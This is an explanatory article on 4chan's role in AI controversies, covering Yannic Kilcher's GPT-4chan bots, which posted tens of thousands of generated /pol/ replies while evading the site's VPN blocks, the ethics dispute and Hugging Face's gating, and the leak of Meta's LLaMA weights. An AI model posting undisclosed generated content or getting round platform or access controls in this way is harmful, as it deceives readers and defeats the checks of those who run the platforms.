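# 4chan under Hiroyuki Nishimura and its part in AI controversies

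## 4chan, its owner and what he has said

4chan is an English-language imageboard, a message board where people post text and pictures, almost always without an account or a name. Christopher Poole, then a 15-year-old student in New York who went by "moot", opened it in October 2003 for anime fans. By 2022 it drew more than 22 million visitors a month, about half of them in the United States. Lolcats and the hacktivist movement Anonymous started on the site, and its users have a long record of harassment campaigns and far-right extremism. The Japanese entrepreneur Hiroyuki Nishimura has owned 4chan since September 2015.

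Under Nishimura, 4chan has figured in several controversies about artificial intelligence. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model, GPT-4chan, on the site's posts and had it post there, and Fortune (2022) covered the ethics dispute that followed. In March 2023 a 4chan user posted a download link for LLaMA, a model that Meta had meant only for people it approved. Other developers have trained models on data that includes 4chan posts. Nishimura did none of these things himself, and whether he could have prevented or undone any of them depends on how the site works.

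### How the site works

Visitors can post comments on 4chan's boards without an account; only staff have accounts. Anyone who leaves the name field blank appears as "Anonymous", and since nobody owns a nickname, two strangers can post under the same one. To prove they wrote an earlier post, users can add a tripcode, a short string that the software computes from a password. Users are hidden from each other, but the people who run the site can use its logs to single out an individual user, as Poole explained to an American court in 2010.

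In 2010 Poole added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, to keep out automated spam. Since 2012 users have been able to skip it by buying a "4chan Pass", so a bot can bypass the site's main barrier to bots if its operator pays.

The site had 75 imageboards in August 2022, each with its own topic and mostly its own rules. /pol/, short for "Politically Incorrect", is the politics board, and its reputation for racist and extremist posts predates its name. In January 2011 Poole deleted the news board, /new/, because racist discussion had taken it over, and later that year he brought it back as /pol/. Posts there carry a country flag based on the poster's internet address, but anyone with a VPN can change the flag, according to *Shades of hatred online*, an article in the journal First Monday. /g/ is the technology board. Users there discuss long-running subjects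 in "general" threads, starting a new one whenever the old one runs out. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) places the LLaMA link in one of these, the AI Chatbot General.

"The site has no memory," Poole said in a 2009 talk. Each board holds a limited number of threads. A reply "bumps" its thread to the top, and threads without replies sink. As users open new threads, the software deletes those at the bottom.

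Volunteers run archives that copy 4chan threads before the software deletes them. One archive, for example, kept a copy of a thread in which Nishimura answered users' questions in his first days as owner. BuzzFeed News' *Here's Why There's Anime Fan Art Of President Trump All Over Your Facebook* later described the thread as deleted. The archives matter a great deal to AI developers because they preserve text that would otherwise have vanished, and anyone can collect it.

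Volunteers do most of the moderation. Poole said in a 2011 interview that there were about 20 moderators. "Janitors" rank below them and can delete posts and recommend bans, but cannot impose them. Nobody reviews a post before it appears. Gianluca Stringhini, an engineering professor at Boston University, said in August 2024 that the moderators seemed to remove only clearly illegal material, such as child pornography.

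### The 2015 sale and who paid for it

Nishimura opened 2channel, a Japanese anonymous board, in 1999. According to SoraNews24 (2015), its simple layout and anonymity led to 4chan. Another site, Futaba Channel, adopted 2channel's anonymous style, and Poole created 4chan by copying Futaba's source code and putting it through an online translator.

Nishimura had lost control of 2channel before the sale. In February 2014 Jim Watkins, whose company was the site's domain registrar, seized the domain and took over as administrator. Watkins said Nishimura owed him money. Nishimura said he had paid and called the takeover an illegal hijacking. The episode showed that control of an anonymous board rests with whoever holds its domain and servers, not with its founder or users.

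Poole stepped down as 4chan's administrator in January 2015, citing the stress of its controversies, and announced its sale to Nishimura that September. He did not disclose the price. Poole wrote that Nishimura was one of the few people who understood what it took to give tens of millions of users a digital home for over a decade, as quoted in Pineda's *Christopher Poole Sells 4chan to 2channel Founder Hiroyuki Nishimura* (2015). The Daily Beast's *Will 4Chan's Shady New Owner Weaponize It?* (2015) was less favorable, reporting that Nishimura had a mixed reputation in Japan, where he was known as a celebrity and free speech activist, among other things.

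Much of the money turned out to be other people's. The magazine WIRED obtained the contract through a freedom of information request, because New York's attorney general had demanded it from 4chan while investigating the May 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo. According to Morrissy (2023), in *WIRED: Good Smile Company Invested US$2.4 Million in 4chan*, a summary for Anime News Network, the toy company Good Smile put in $2.4 million, the Japanese internet company Dwango $4.8 million and Nishimura $800,000 of his own. If those sums are the whole of it, he supplied a tenth of $8 million. (Anime News Network has a stake in the story, which it disclosed: its majority owner belongs to the Kadokawa group, as does Dwango.)

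Nishimura had ties to both investors, Dwango and Good Smile. He was a director of a Dwango subsidiary until 2013. In December 2022 he confirmed to the Japanese outlet Shueisha Online that Good Smile was connected with 4chan. He said that he and the company's president, Takanori Aki, had met at an anime convention and become friends, and that Good Smile was in the process of leaving the agreement. Good Smile described its role as a "passive investment", Gizmodo reported. There is no claim in this reporting that either company ran the boards.

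### What an owner controls

Nishimura controls 4chan mainly through its domain, budget, staff and list of boards. He has used the first two publicly. In November 2018 he moved the tamer boards to a separate domain. He said that most advertising companies had blacklisted 4chan and that a cleaner address might win some of them back. By December 2023 all the boards had returned to the old domain.

Other people have controlled 4chan's content from day to day. The site's filings with the New York attorney general record a 2015 agreement to pay a managing moderator, who goes by "RapeApe", $3,000 a month. The fee had risen to $4,400 by May 2022. Current and former moderators told Vice in 2020 that RapeApe wanted to make the site a recruiting ground for the far right and that Nishimura left moderation mostly to him. Neither man answered the allegations, which came from people with grievances. But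 the payments show that delegation was a choice, because an owner who pays a head moderator can instruct or replace that person.

In May 2026 the Adult Requests board disappeared after claims that people were using it to request deepfaked nudes of celebrities. This is the closest thing on record to 4chan acting against a use of AI, and it is unclear whether Nishimura made the decision.

No owner of such a site can take back material that has already been copied. A moderator can delete a post containing a download link, but the linked file remains on other people's computers. Deleting a thread doesn't remove the archive's copy or one that a developer has already used to train a model. Because users don't have accounts, a banned user can also be hard to tell from a new one.

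A hacker took the site down in April 2025 and leaked its source code. PC Gamer's *A week after a major hack brought down 4chan* suggested it might be gone for good, but it returned on April 25. It went offline again on October 21, 2026, in response to a software vulnerability called PHP2Shell. In March 2026 the British regulator Ofcom fined 4chan a total of £520,000. The largest part was for having no age checks, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026). A US judge dismissed 4chan's lawsuit against Ofcom on September 15, but Ofcom's chief executive conceded in October that the regulator might never collect the money if foreign courts got in the way. 4chan's lawyer celebrates this admission in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026).

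### Language models in brief

GPT-4chan and LLaMA are both language models, programs that learn from text to predict what text comes next. The program handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any opening it computes a probability for every token that could follow. During training it makes a prediction, compares it with the token that really came next, and adjusts its internal numbers so that this token would have looked a little more likely. What training pushes down is the average of

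−log p(next token | all the tokens before it),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The quantity is zero if the model was certain and right, and grows as the real continuation looked less likely to it. To write, the program picks a token according to its own predictions, adds it to the text, and goes round again. Nothing in the formula rewards truth or decency. The model learns to continue the text that people chose for it, so the choice matters.

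A model's weights are its internal numbers. Anyone who has the weights file can run and alter the model without the developer's help or permission, so a leak is serious for the company.

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns grammar, facts and many styles of writing from an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of text, which makes the model's predictions more like that text. A model fine-tuned on /pol/ will tend to continue a sentence the way a /pol/ user would. If the same posts are used in pretraining instead, they are a small part of a huge mixture, and their effect is much harder to determine.

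### Nishimura's statements and silences

Searches in Japanese and English found no statement by Nishimura about GPT-4chan, the LLaMA leak, or developers training models on 4chan posts. He may well have made one, since he is a television personality and prolific author in Japan, and a text search can easily miss a passing remark on a broadcast.

It would be in character for Nishimura to stay silent, at least about 4chan's content. The gravest case is the Buffalo shooting. Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022) reported that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, had concluded that racist and violent material on "4chan, Reddit, and elsewhere" radicalized the suspect. According to Duffy and O'Brien, in *Following Buffalo shooting, 4chan shows how some platforms are accountable only to themselves*, neither the site nor its owner had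 issued a statement in the days after the attack, while users were still sharing copies of the gunman's video. If he did not comment on that, there is little reason to read much into his silence about a chatbot.

Nishimura gave his fullest account of his responsibility for other people's posts to WIRED in 2008, before he owned 4chan. He had lost a string of libel suits over 2channel and had not paid the damages. He said he would delete things if a verdict required it but would not pay, and asked whether a phone company would feel responsible for a threatening call.

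The comparison to a phone company is partly fair, since neither a phone company nor 4chan looks at a message before passing it on. But a phone company does not display calls to millions of strangers, sell advertising beside them, or have moderators who decide which ones stay up. Even if the comparison held, the argument would cover only what users say. It doesn't clearly apply to an outsider who copies the posts to build something else, and in that case the users might just as well be the ones complaining.

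4chan's position on Ofcom is tougher than the one Nishimura took in 2008, though it comes from the company's lawyer and not from him. The company argues that the American constitution protects it entirely from British demands. Byrne writes that his client has "already priced in" the chance that Britain will block the site, and has a constitutional right not to help. No court has yet ruled on the constitutional argument. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act Enforcement* (Curcio, 2026) explains that the judge found Ofcom immune from the suit as an arm of a foreign government, and left the free speech question until Ofcom tries to collect in the United States.

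When Nishimura talks about 4chan, he tends to discuss the money and equipment needed to keep it running, sometimes quite frankly. In October 2016, in a post titled "Winter is Coming", he told users that the site could not cover its server and network costs. "We had tried to keep 4chan as is. But I failed," he wrote, and apologized. The 2018 announcement was about advertisers. After the 2025 hack, his account and the site's posted that repairs were under way and 4chan would be back.

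In March 2026 Nishimura joined POPOPO, a Japanese social network built around video calls in a virtual world, along with the animation director Hideaki Anno and the singer Gackt. Its promoters billed it as the last social network that humans would make before the AI era, or, in Automaton's (2026) headline, "humanity's last non-AI made social network". The slogan is about who built the app, and it doesn't commit Nishimura to a view on whether companies should train models on what people post, there or on 4chan. Another director is Nobuo Kawakami, the founder of Dwango, who was president of its parent company when Nishimura bought 4chan with Dwango's money.

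## A language model trained on /pol/ and released onto it

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher, runs a YouTube channel that mostly explains new AI papers. On June 3, 2022, he released a video about GPT-4chan, a model he had trained on posts from /pol/, and the bots he had used to post its output there. He got the idea from Elon Musk's claim that Twitter had far more bots than the official 5 percent, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* The work took about three months. Kilcher first planned to write a paper that treated the bots as a sort of Turing test, but he dropped the idea. Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported this in The Gradient (2022), based on messages from Kilcher's public chat server.

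### The data and the model

Kilcher used posts that other people had already collected. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) had published 134.5 million of them, from more than 3.3 million /pol/ threads that ran between June 2016 and November 2019. The researchers' crawler used 4chan's public API to fetch the list of live threads every five minutes. When a thread dropped off the list, the crawler copied it in full from the archive where 4chan keeps dead threads for up to a week. The dataset lacks about 6 percent of threads, which were already gone by then, apparently because janitors had removed them for breaking the rules. It also has no pictures.

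The researchers wanted to help others study how material spreads from 4chan to the rest of the web, and to train programs that recognize hate speech. They gave each post a toxicity score, a classifier's rating of how rude or hateful it is. They wrote that collecting and releasing the posts did not violate 4chan's terms for the interface. Under Nishimura, 4chan contributed little to GPT-4chan beyond keeping that interface open to anyone who wanted to copy the boards.

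Kilcher chose GPT-J, from the open-source group EleutherAI, as his base model. It has 6 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI's better-known GPT-3 would not have worked because its guardrails prevented this kind of use, as the graduate student Kathryn Cramer pointed out in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J for one epoch, or one pass through the dataset. He kept the structure of the threads in the training text, so the model learned how posts replied to one another as well as how people on /pol/ write. A Reddit user pasted some of its output under ykilcher's announcement, *This is the worst AI ever*. The output included post numbers, and most of the replies began with the number of the post they answered.

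Another user in that Reddit thread typed "hi" and got a rant about illegal immigrants and Black Americans, with slurs. But someone who typed "The meaning of life" got a paragraph of earnest self-help, which another user suggested came from the underlying model, GPT-J. That is probably right, because fine-tuning does not erase what a model learned in pretraining, and a prompt that sounds nothing like /pol/ can still produce text that reflects that earlier training.

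### The bots

A language model only produces text, so Kilcher wrote a separate program to read threads and post replies. He called the program the hard part of the engineering and never released it. 4chan blocks popular VPNs, and Kilcher took care to evade its defenses, according to Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*. He used a VPN that made the posts appear to come from the Seychelles, and /pol/ put that country's flag on every post.

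The first bot made about 1,500 posts in its first 24 hours, according to the technology site Input. That is one every 58 seconds, day and night, from a country that /pol/ users seldom see. They noticed, and opened threads to work out who "seychelles anon" was. Some suspected a bot and others a government operation, while a few thought the poster was real, one of them because it had mentioned a wife. The best clue was the number of blank replies, according to The Next Web. Real users also post without text, but then they usually attach a picture, which the bot could not do. (The dataset probably explains the habit. Once the pictures are gone, a reply that was only a picture looks like an empty reply, and the model learned to write those too.)

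Kilcher switched the bot off after 48 hours. Most users had not noticed that nine other bots had also been running on the second day. Together they posted about 15,000 times in 24 hours. He then modified the bots and ran them for one more day. By the time he stopped for good, they had made over 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads.

All these counts come from Kilcher, and nobody seems to have checked them against an archive of the board. They are consistent with each other, since ten bots posting at the first one's rate would produce 15,000 posts a day. Kilcher also said that the bots wrote more than 10 percent of all posts on /pol/ that day. The Next Web puts the board's traffic at around 150,000 posts a day, which makes the share 10 percent, or 9 percent if that figure excludes the bots. Papasavva and colleagues measured an average of 112,300 a day in their earlier period, which would make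 the share 12 or 13 percent. Kilcher's claim is therefore about right for the busiest day, but over all three days the share was closer to 7 percent, using the higher traffic figure.

4chan itself took little visible action. Kilcher tweeted on June 8 that even 4chan would block a bot like this, "as they did me". He didn't say in that tweet when this happened, or whether a moderator or an automatic filter was responsible. By his account, he turned the bots off himself both times, so any block before the end cannot have lasted long. Users detected the bots, and the searches described earlier found no comment from Nishimura.

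Users kept accusing each other of being bots for days after the bots were gone, Engadget reported. "Seychelles" became slang on the board. Kurenkov noticed that even users who had correctly guessed they were dealing with bots didn't mention language models. ChatGPT would not be released for about another six months, and people used to crude spam programs on the board had little reason to expect a bot that could follow an argument.

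### Was it more truthful than GPT-3?

In the video, Kilcher said his "horrible, terrible model" was more truthful than any other GPT, as quoted in AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. He based this on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. He wrote in *GPT-4chan*, the model's documentation page (or model card), that it "significantly" outperformed GPT-J and GPT-3 on the test. By that he meant that the differences were larger than the standard errors, which is less strict than the usual research standard of about two standard errors.

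In the multiple-choice part, a model has to pick the one true answer from four or five. GPT-4chan scored 0.225, about the same as the 0.226 expected from random guessing. It got 184 of the 817 questions right, where guessing would get about 185.

Kurenkov's objection in The Gradient rests mainly on the fact that GPT-J and GPT-3 scored worse than random guessing. Models trained to predict human writing assign a high probability to popular falsehoods because people write them so often. If a question has four answers, one true and one a well-known myth, a model that picks the myth half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other three will be right about 17 percent of the time. If the model is then damaged so that it picks at random, it will be right 25 percent of the time, so its score rises by half even though it has lost information. Kurenkov thought this was most likely what fine-tuning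 on /pol/ had done, and predicted that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would raise the score at least as much.

He doesn't report trying that, but the numbers are what one would expect if his explanation is right. If /pol/'s distrust of received wisdom had taught the model something true, the model should have scored better than guessing, as a newer Anthropic model did around that time with 0.31.

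GPT-4chan also did better in the other part of the test, where models write their own answers. This result is harder to dismiss than the multiple-choice score because chance doesn't explain it as directly, but it is hard to say what it measures. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model can gain points by refusing to answer or by making a true remark about something else. Kurenkov added that the automatic judge, itself a version of GPT-3, had probably never graded answers written in the style of /pol/.

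Kilcher later said that his point had been to expose a flaw in TruthfulQA. Kurenkov knew of no place where he had presented the result that way. This seems a bit harsh, because The Next Web understood him to be suggesting it, and Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, an essay on the case, also describes him as criticizing the test. But when a critic said on Twitter that Kilcher had designed the model to produce harmful content, he answered that it was more truthful than GPT-3 by standard measures, without mentioning the flaw. He can't really use the score to defend the model if he thinks the test is flawed.

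### The argument over harm

Critics objected to the bots and to the public release of the weights, and people often conflated these two objections. Few critics objected to the training. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, wrote that there was nothing wrong with building a model on 4chan posts and testing it.

Writing as KCramer in *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Cramer said she thought Kilcher was responsible for 30,000 unfiltered posts. She had tried the demo four times with harmless tweets as prompts and got something vile three times, including a conspiracy theory about Jews in response to a sentence about the climate. From this she guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the posts were toxic, but four trials are too few to support that figure. Kilcher told Vice that his bots were "by far the mildest,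 most timid content" on 4chan, but gave no measurement. He had logged the bots' exchanges and offered the logs to researchers who asked, so researchers could have settled the matter.

Oakden-Rayner objected that Kilcher had exposed people to generated hate speech without their knowledge or consent, on a site with many teenage readers and a known risk of radicalization, and that no research ethics board would have approved it. Kilcher replied that he was a YouTuber playing a prank, not an academic, and that people on /pol/ expect both bots and bad language. Being a YouTuber is a weak defense. It may explain why no board had authority over him, but readers experienced the posts the same way regardless of his profession, and he had once planned to get a paper out of the project. His point about /pol/ is stronger, because anyone reading it that week was already seeing a great deal of similar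 material from people who meant it. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought the bots might still have hardened opinions there, and that it was "not impossible" that they had pushed somebody over the edge. He was right, though nobody could establish much more than that.

Kilcher defended the release of the weights by asking Oakden-Rayner for one concrete harm that GPT-4chan had caused and that people could not have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. Several people thought this was the wrong question. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that nobody has to wait for the first fire before condemning someone who throws gas station gift cards over a prison wall. Kurenkov compared the release to handing out a malware toolkit and pointing out a few days later that no one had been hacked yet. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote on AI for the Red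 Cross, worried that a coordinated team could make far more posts than the 30,000 one person had made in a few days.

Kilcher answered some of this criticism by saying that the model was hard to aim at a target and usually misbehaved in odd ways. He had withheld the posting program, and most websites require logins that would have stopped it. He admitted that the effect of publishing more information "is never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant here. Kurenkov replied that a would-be troll now had an explanation of the method, a finished model and the code to run it on a server, which would save real work for someone who can program but knows nothing about AI.

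How much this saved depends on what else was available. GPT-J and the dataset were both free, as Kurenkov himself noted, and a capable person could have rebuilt GPT-4chan without Kilcher's help. His challenge therefore has some force when applied to the weights, but none when applied to the bots, because he deployed those himself. Critics could hardly have met his demand for an instance of harm even if he was wrong, since the readers were anonymous and the threads soon disappeared, so the lack of a known victim is weak evidence in his favor.

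After speaking up in the quarrel over the model, Oakden-Rayner received a stream of transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. He told The Verge in *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022) that if he had to criticize himself, it would mostly be for starting the project at all, because he could have spent the time on something with a better outcome for the community.

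On June 21 two Stanford professors, the computer scientist Percy Liang and the political scientist Rob Reich, circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". They wrote that training a model on toxic speech could be reasonable, for example to detect it, but that posting the output deceptively on 4chan did not meet "any test of reasonableness" and that Kilcher's actions deserved censure. AI Business reported that the signatories were condemning the model's creation, but Liang and Reich had condemned only its deployment. By July 5 the statement had 360 signatures, including those of the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and of Kurenkov, whose article had called Kilcher's actions harmful and unethical only "to some extent". Antonis Papasavva and Savvas Zannettou, two of the five researchers who had released the dataset of posts for people to study, also signed.

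Some thought the statement went too far. Dustin Tran, a senior researcher at Google Brain, also opposed unrestricted deployment, but Analytics India Magazine quoted him as saying that a condemnation letter against one independent researcher smelled of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". He thought there must be more civil and useful approaches. Liang and Reich had left themselves open to this criticism by saying that the AI community lacked norms for releasing and using such models, since it is awkward to censure someone publicly under norms that don't exist yet. They would presumably answer that some conduct is bad enough not to need a written rule. The two sides really disagreed about whether three days of bots on /pol/ was that bad.

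### Hugging Face and the copies

Unlike 4chan, Hugging Face had to decide what to do about the model. Kilcher had uploaded the weights there, with a demo that let visitors try the model in their browsers. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face employee, confirmed that Kilcher had contacted the company beforehand. But gating, which lets people download a model only after they apply or accept conditions, was not ready, and Tunstall said afterward that the company probably should have asked Kilcher to wait. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that Hugging Face also had no content policy that covered the case.

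Three days after the release, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion Cramer had opened. He called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would have tried to talk Kilcher out of it. But after much internal debate, Hugging Face was keeping the model up, as long as the demo stayed off and the card and video clearly warned people about the model's problems. Delangue thought researchers could learn from comparing it with other models, and that it might also help them study the parts of the web, including 4chan, that were already in the training data of large models.

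He mentioned that the company was working on gating, and users immediately asked why the model should stay open in the meantime. People had already downloaded it more than a thousand times, and turning off the demo didn't address this, since anyone running bots would use the weights rather than a web page. On June 7 Delangue announced a rushed first version of gating and applied it to GPT-4chan. Soon afterward, with the count past 1,400, Hugging Face disabled downloads altogether and posted a notice that using the model to generate hate speech or spam on sites that prohibit bots was misuse.

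One user objected that "a model is a tool", and Gorwa and Veale think this is why such cases are hard for a hosting company. A site can read a hateful post before deciding to remove it, but a model's host has to guess what strangers will do with the model. The same weights could help one person build a hate speech detector and another run a harassment campaign. Gating is a sensible response because it lets the host ask people what they want the model for, but it has to be in place before the first download.

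By the time access closed, a user called Aspie96 had uploaded the repository to GitHub and the weights to the Internet Archive, and had posted the links on Hugging Face and Reddit. There was also a torrent. Kilcher added a note to the model card saying that he had nothing to do with any torrents or backups and asking people who tried them to be safe. Below it he listed the original files' checksums, short codes that let people check whether a downloaded copy matches the original. Other people later fine-tuned new models on 4chan posts, though the developer of the *GPT4chan Series Release* excluded posts from /pol/.

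## How Meta's LLaMA weights spread from a 4chan link

Meta restricted access to LLaMA's weights from the first day, whereas Hugging Face had restricted GPT-4chan only after more than a thousand people had downloaded it. LLaMA's weights still leaked within about a week. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), dated February 24, presented four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The code for running them was public. Meta said that, to prevent misuse, it was releasing the weights under a noncommercial license and granting access case by case to applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry labs.

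Much of the models' appeal was their small size. According to *LLaMA* (2023), the accompanying research paper, the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks despite being less than a tenth of its size, and could run on a single graphics processor. Meta's researchers achieved this by training small models on far more text than usual, up to 1.4 trillion tokens. This made training more expensive but the models cheaper to run.

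Before the release, Meta's legal and policy teams warned the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that opening up the technology might help people with bad intentions and that Meta would take the blame, according to The New York Times (2023). The case-by-case release looks like a compromise with those teams. But Meta sent the model to 4,000 outside researchers. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the files on, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999^4000, or about 98 percent. Even if only 1,000 of them had the files in the first week, the chance is 63 percent.

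### From /g/ to everywhere else

A user called "llamanon" posted a link to a torrent of the weights in the AI Chatbot General thread on /g/. Torrents share files directly between users' computers, so there was no central copy to remove. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time (16:15 UTC) on Thursday, March 2. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* date it to Friday, March 3. American time zones don't explain the difference, because it was still Thursday morning in the United States. The earlier date is probably right, because by 23:05 UTC on March 2 someone had already proposed the torrent to Meta on GitHub, where the company kept LLaMA's code.

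The proposal was a joke at Meta's expense. It was a GitHub "pull request", a change to a project's files that anyone can suggest. It was titled "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and would have replaced Meta's application form with the torrent link. 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* calls its author the alleged leaker, but anyone who had seen the 4chan thread could have written it.

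By March 4, copies were also on Hugging Face. Meta sent takedown requests on March 6, and Hugging Face complied. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a notice that Hugging Face's Clément Delangue had made public, in which Meta complained of "unauthorized distribution". Delangue also cautioned users against uploading the weights.

Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which a contractor sent to GitHub on March 20, targeted llama-dl, a repository with a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories because the contractor had alleged that all or most of the copies infringed to the same extent as the original. Some users argued that nobody can own the copyright in a model's weights, which would have left Meta with little to enforce.

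Meta publicly played down the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. The company refused to discuss the files' authenticity or origin with The Verge. Engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked version with an official one and found that they matched.

### Did 4chan leak it?

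*Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, says "4chan leaked it." Shawn Presser, the independent AI researcher behind llama-dl, gives a more complicated account in an interview transcript he published under his username, shawwn.

Presser started downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained a working download link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant. He used it to download the models directly from Meta's servers in about half an hour, then told people on Twitter. Meta disabled the link within two hours, at around 2:43 a.m. US Central time on March 5, by which time it had apparently been in a public torrent for more than two days. Presser, who was partying with friends, ran down to his basement, copied everything to a storage service that doesn't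 charge for downloads, and had a new link up by 3:58 a.m.

On his download page, *llama-dl*, Presser describes checking the torrent against the files from Meta's servers. Torrent software compares files with stored fingerprints before it shares them, and it began sharing Meta's files immediately. The torrent therefore held exactly what Meta was sending to researchers.

So the files went from Meta to an approved applicant, then into a torrent, then to anyone who followed llamanon's link. Presser assumed that the applicant was the leaker and doubted that it was a Meta employee. Futurism also thought the leaker had most likely been given early access. This is plausible, but the applicant's download link shows only whose access somebody used. The applicant could have passed it to a friend who made the torrent, and llamanon could be either of them or a third person. Presser pointed out that Meta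 could probably have identified the applicant by checking the download link against its records, but press coverage of the leak that month named nobody.

4chan itself displayed a link to files on other people's computers. Its users did more, including writing a step-by-step guide to running the models. The weights leaked *on* 4chan, but describing them as "leaked by 4chan" leaves out the person Meta had approved. Nishimura has no role in any of these accounts.

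### Fitting the model on a home computer

A leaked model is of little use to people who can't run it. The computer has to hold the weights in memory, and they take up

bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Meta supplied the weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, so the 7-billion-parameter model needed about 14 GB and the 65-billion-parameter model about 130 GB. The files on Presser's page are 13.5 GB and 130.6 GB. A gaming computer with a good graphics card could barely hold the smallest model, while the largest needed several expensive data-center cards.

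Quantization gets around this by storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the number of values a weight can take from 65,536 to 16, which makes the model's predictions somewhat worse. But it shrinks the 7-billion-parameter model to about 3.5 GB and the 65-billion-parameter model to about 33 GB, plus some working memory.

Within days, users found ways to run the models on less hardware. By March 5 someone was running the largest model at 8 bits, or 65 GB, on one rented 80 GB card for $1.50 an hour, according to a comment Presser added to a later version of *llama-dl*. By March 9, *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023) had instructions for cards with as little as 6 GB. The next day the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which can run the models without a graphics card. Stella Biderman, the director of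 EleutherAI, had told The Verge that hardware would be the "number one constraint". She was speaking of the largest model and was right about it, since even at 4 bits it took 33 GB, too much for a gaming card. For the small models, the constraint had mostly gone by the end of the following week.

The early output was often poor. When one user asked about the meaning of life, the model replied that it was "not really a party girl". Presser blamed Meta's example code, which did nothing to discourage repetition. He added a penalty for tokens the model had already used, changed some other settings, and decided that LLaMA was close to GPT-3. This was an impression based largely on a couple of hours of Star Trek prompts, but it helps explain why opinion of the model improved so quickly.

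### Spam, phishing and the Senate

The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish tweeted, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," and called open-sourcing these models a terrible idea. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were more skeptical, writing that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for a while but there didn't seem to be any documented cases. That was a fair reply to confident predictions, but it couldn't settle much, because ChatGPT was only three months old and people can't tell from a phishing email which program wrote it.

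Presser thought that misusing a language model takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend to lack. He did worry about automated phone calls that cheat old people out of their savings. He also recalled that people had called the largest version of GPT-2 dangerous, and that four years later nobody cared about it. But each new model can do more than the last, so one harmless release is weak evidence that the next will be harmless. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made roughly this point when he wrote that every additional model in circulation was another roll of the dice on someone finding a dangerous feature. Presser partly agreed, since he expected such models might become dangerous within ten years, but he thought they weren't yet.

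*Runaway LLaMA* argued that openness does more good than harm, but that the leak had produced the worst combination, because bad actors would use the files while conscientious researchers obeyed the license. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution made a similar point to CyberScoop, saying the model was still fairly closed to the public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. This argument could support releasing the weights to everyone or to no one. Biderman worried that if people abused a company's good-faith attempt to share a model, it would become harder for others to release theirs.

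On June 6 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg. In their letter, published by the US Senate (2023), they blamed Meta and did not mention 4chan. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and called the model's appearance on torrent sites regrettable but predictable. They wrote that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" and appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment. They asked Meta to tell them by June 15 how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered keeping the weights on its own servers and letting researchers use the model remotely.

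The senators granted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. Their main objection, which is correct and their best argument, was that a company can update a model it hosts or cut off abusers, but can do neither once the weights are public. They also gave a weaker example, in which ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be somebody's son in need of money and LLaMA complied. LLaMA was a raw model, unlike ChatGPT, and training it to refuse would have given limited protection, since anyone with the weights can train it again.

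In VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, called the letter a "nasty gram" and a threat to open source. The letter did not deter Meta. Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming the company's commitment to open science, and later that month VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans for a wider release.

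### What people did with open weights

Researchers at Stanford soon fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. They withheld Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta. Academics could apply for access to LLaMA, so work like this did not depend on the leak. Hobbyists and others whom Meta had turned down or not yet answered gained the most from the leak.

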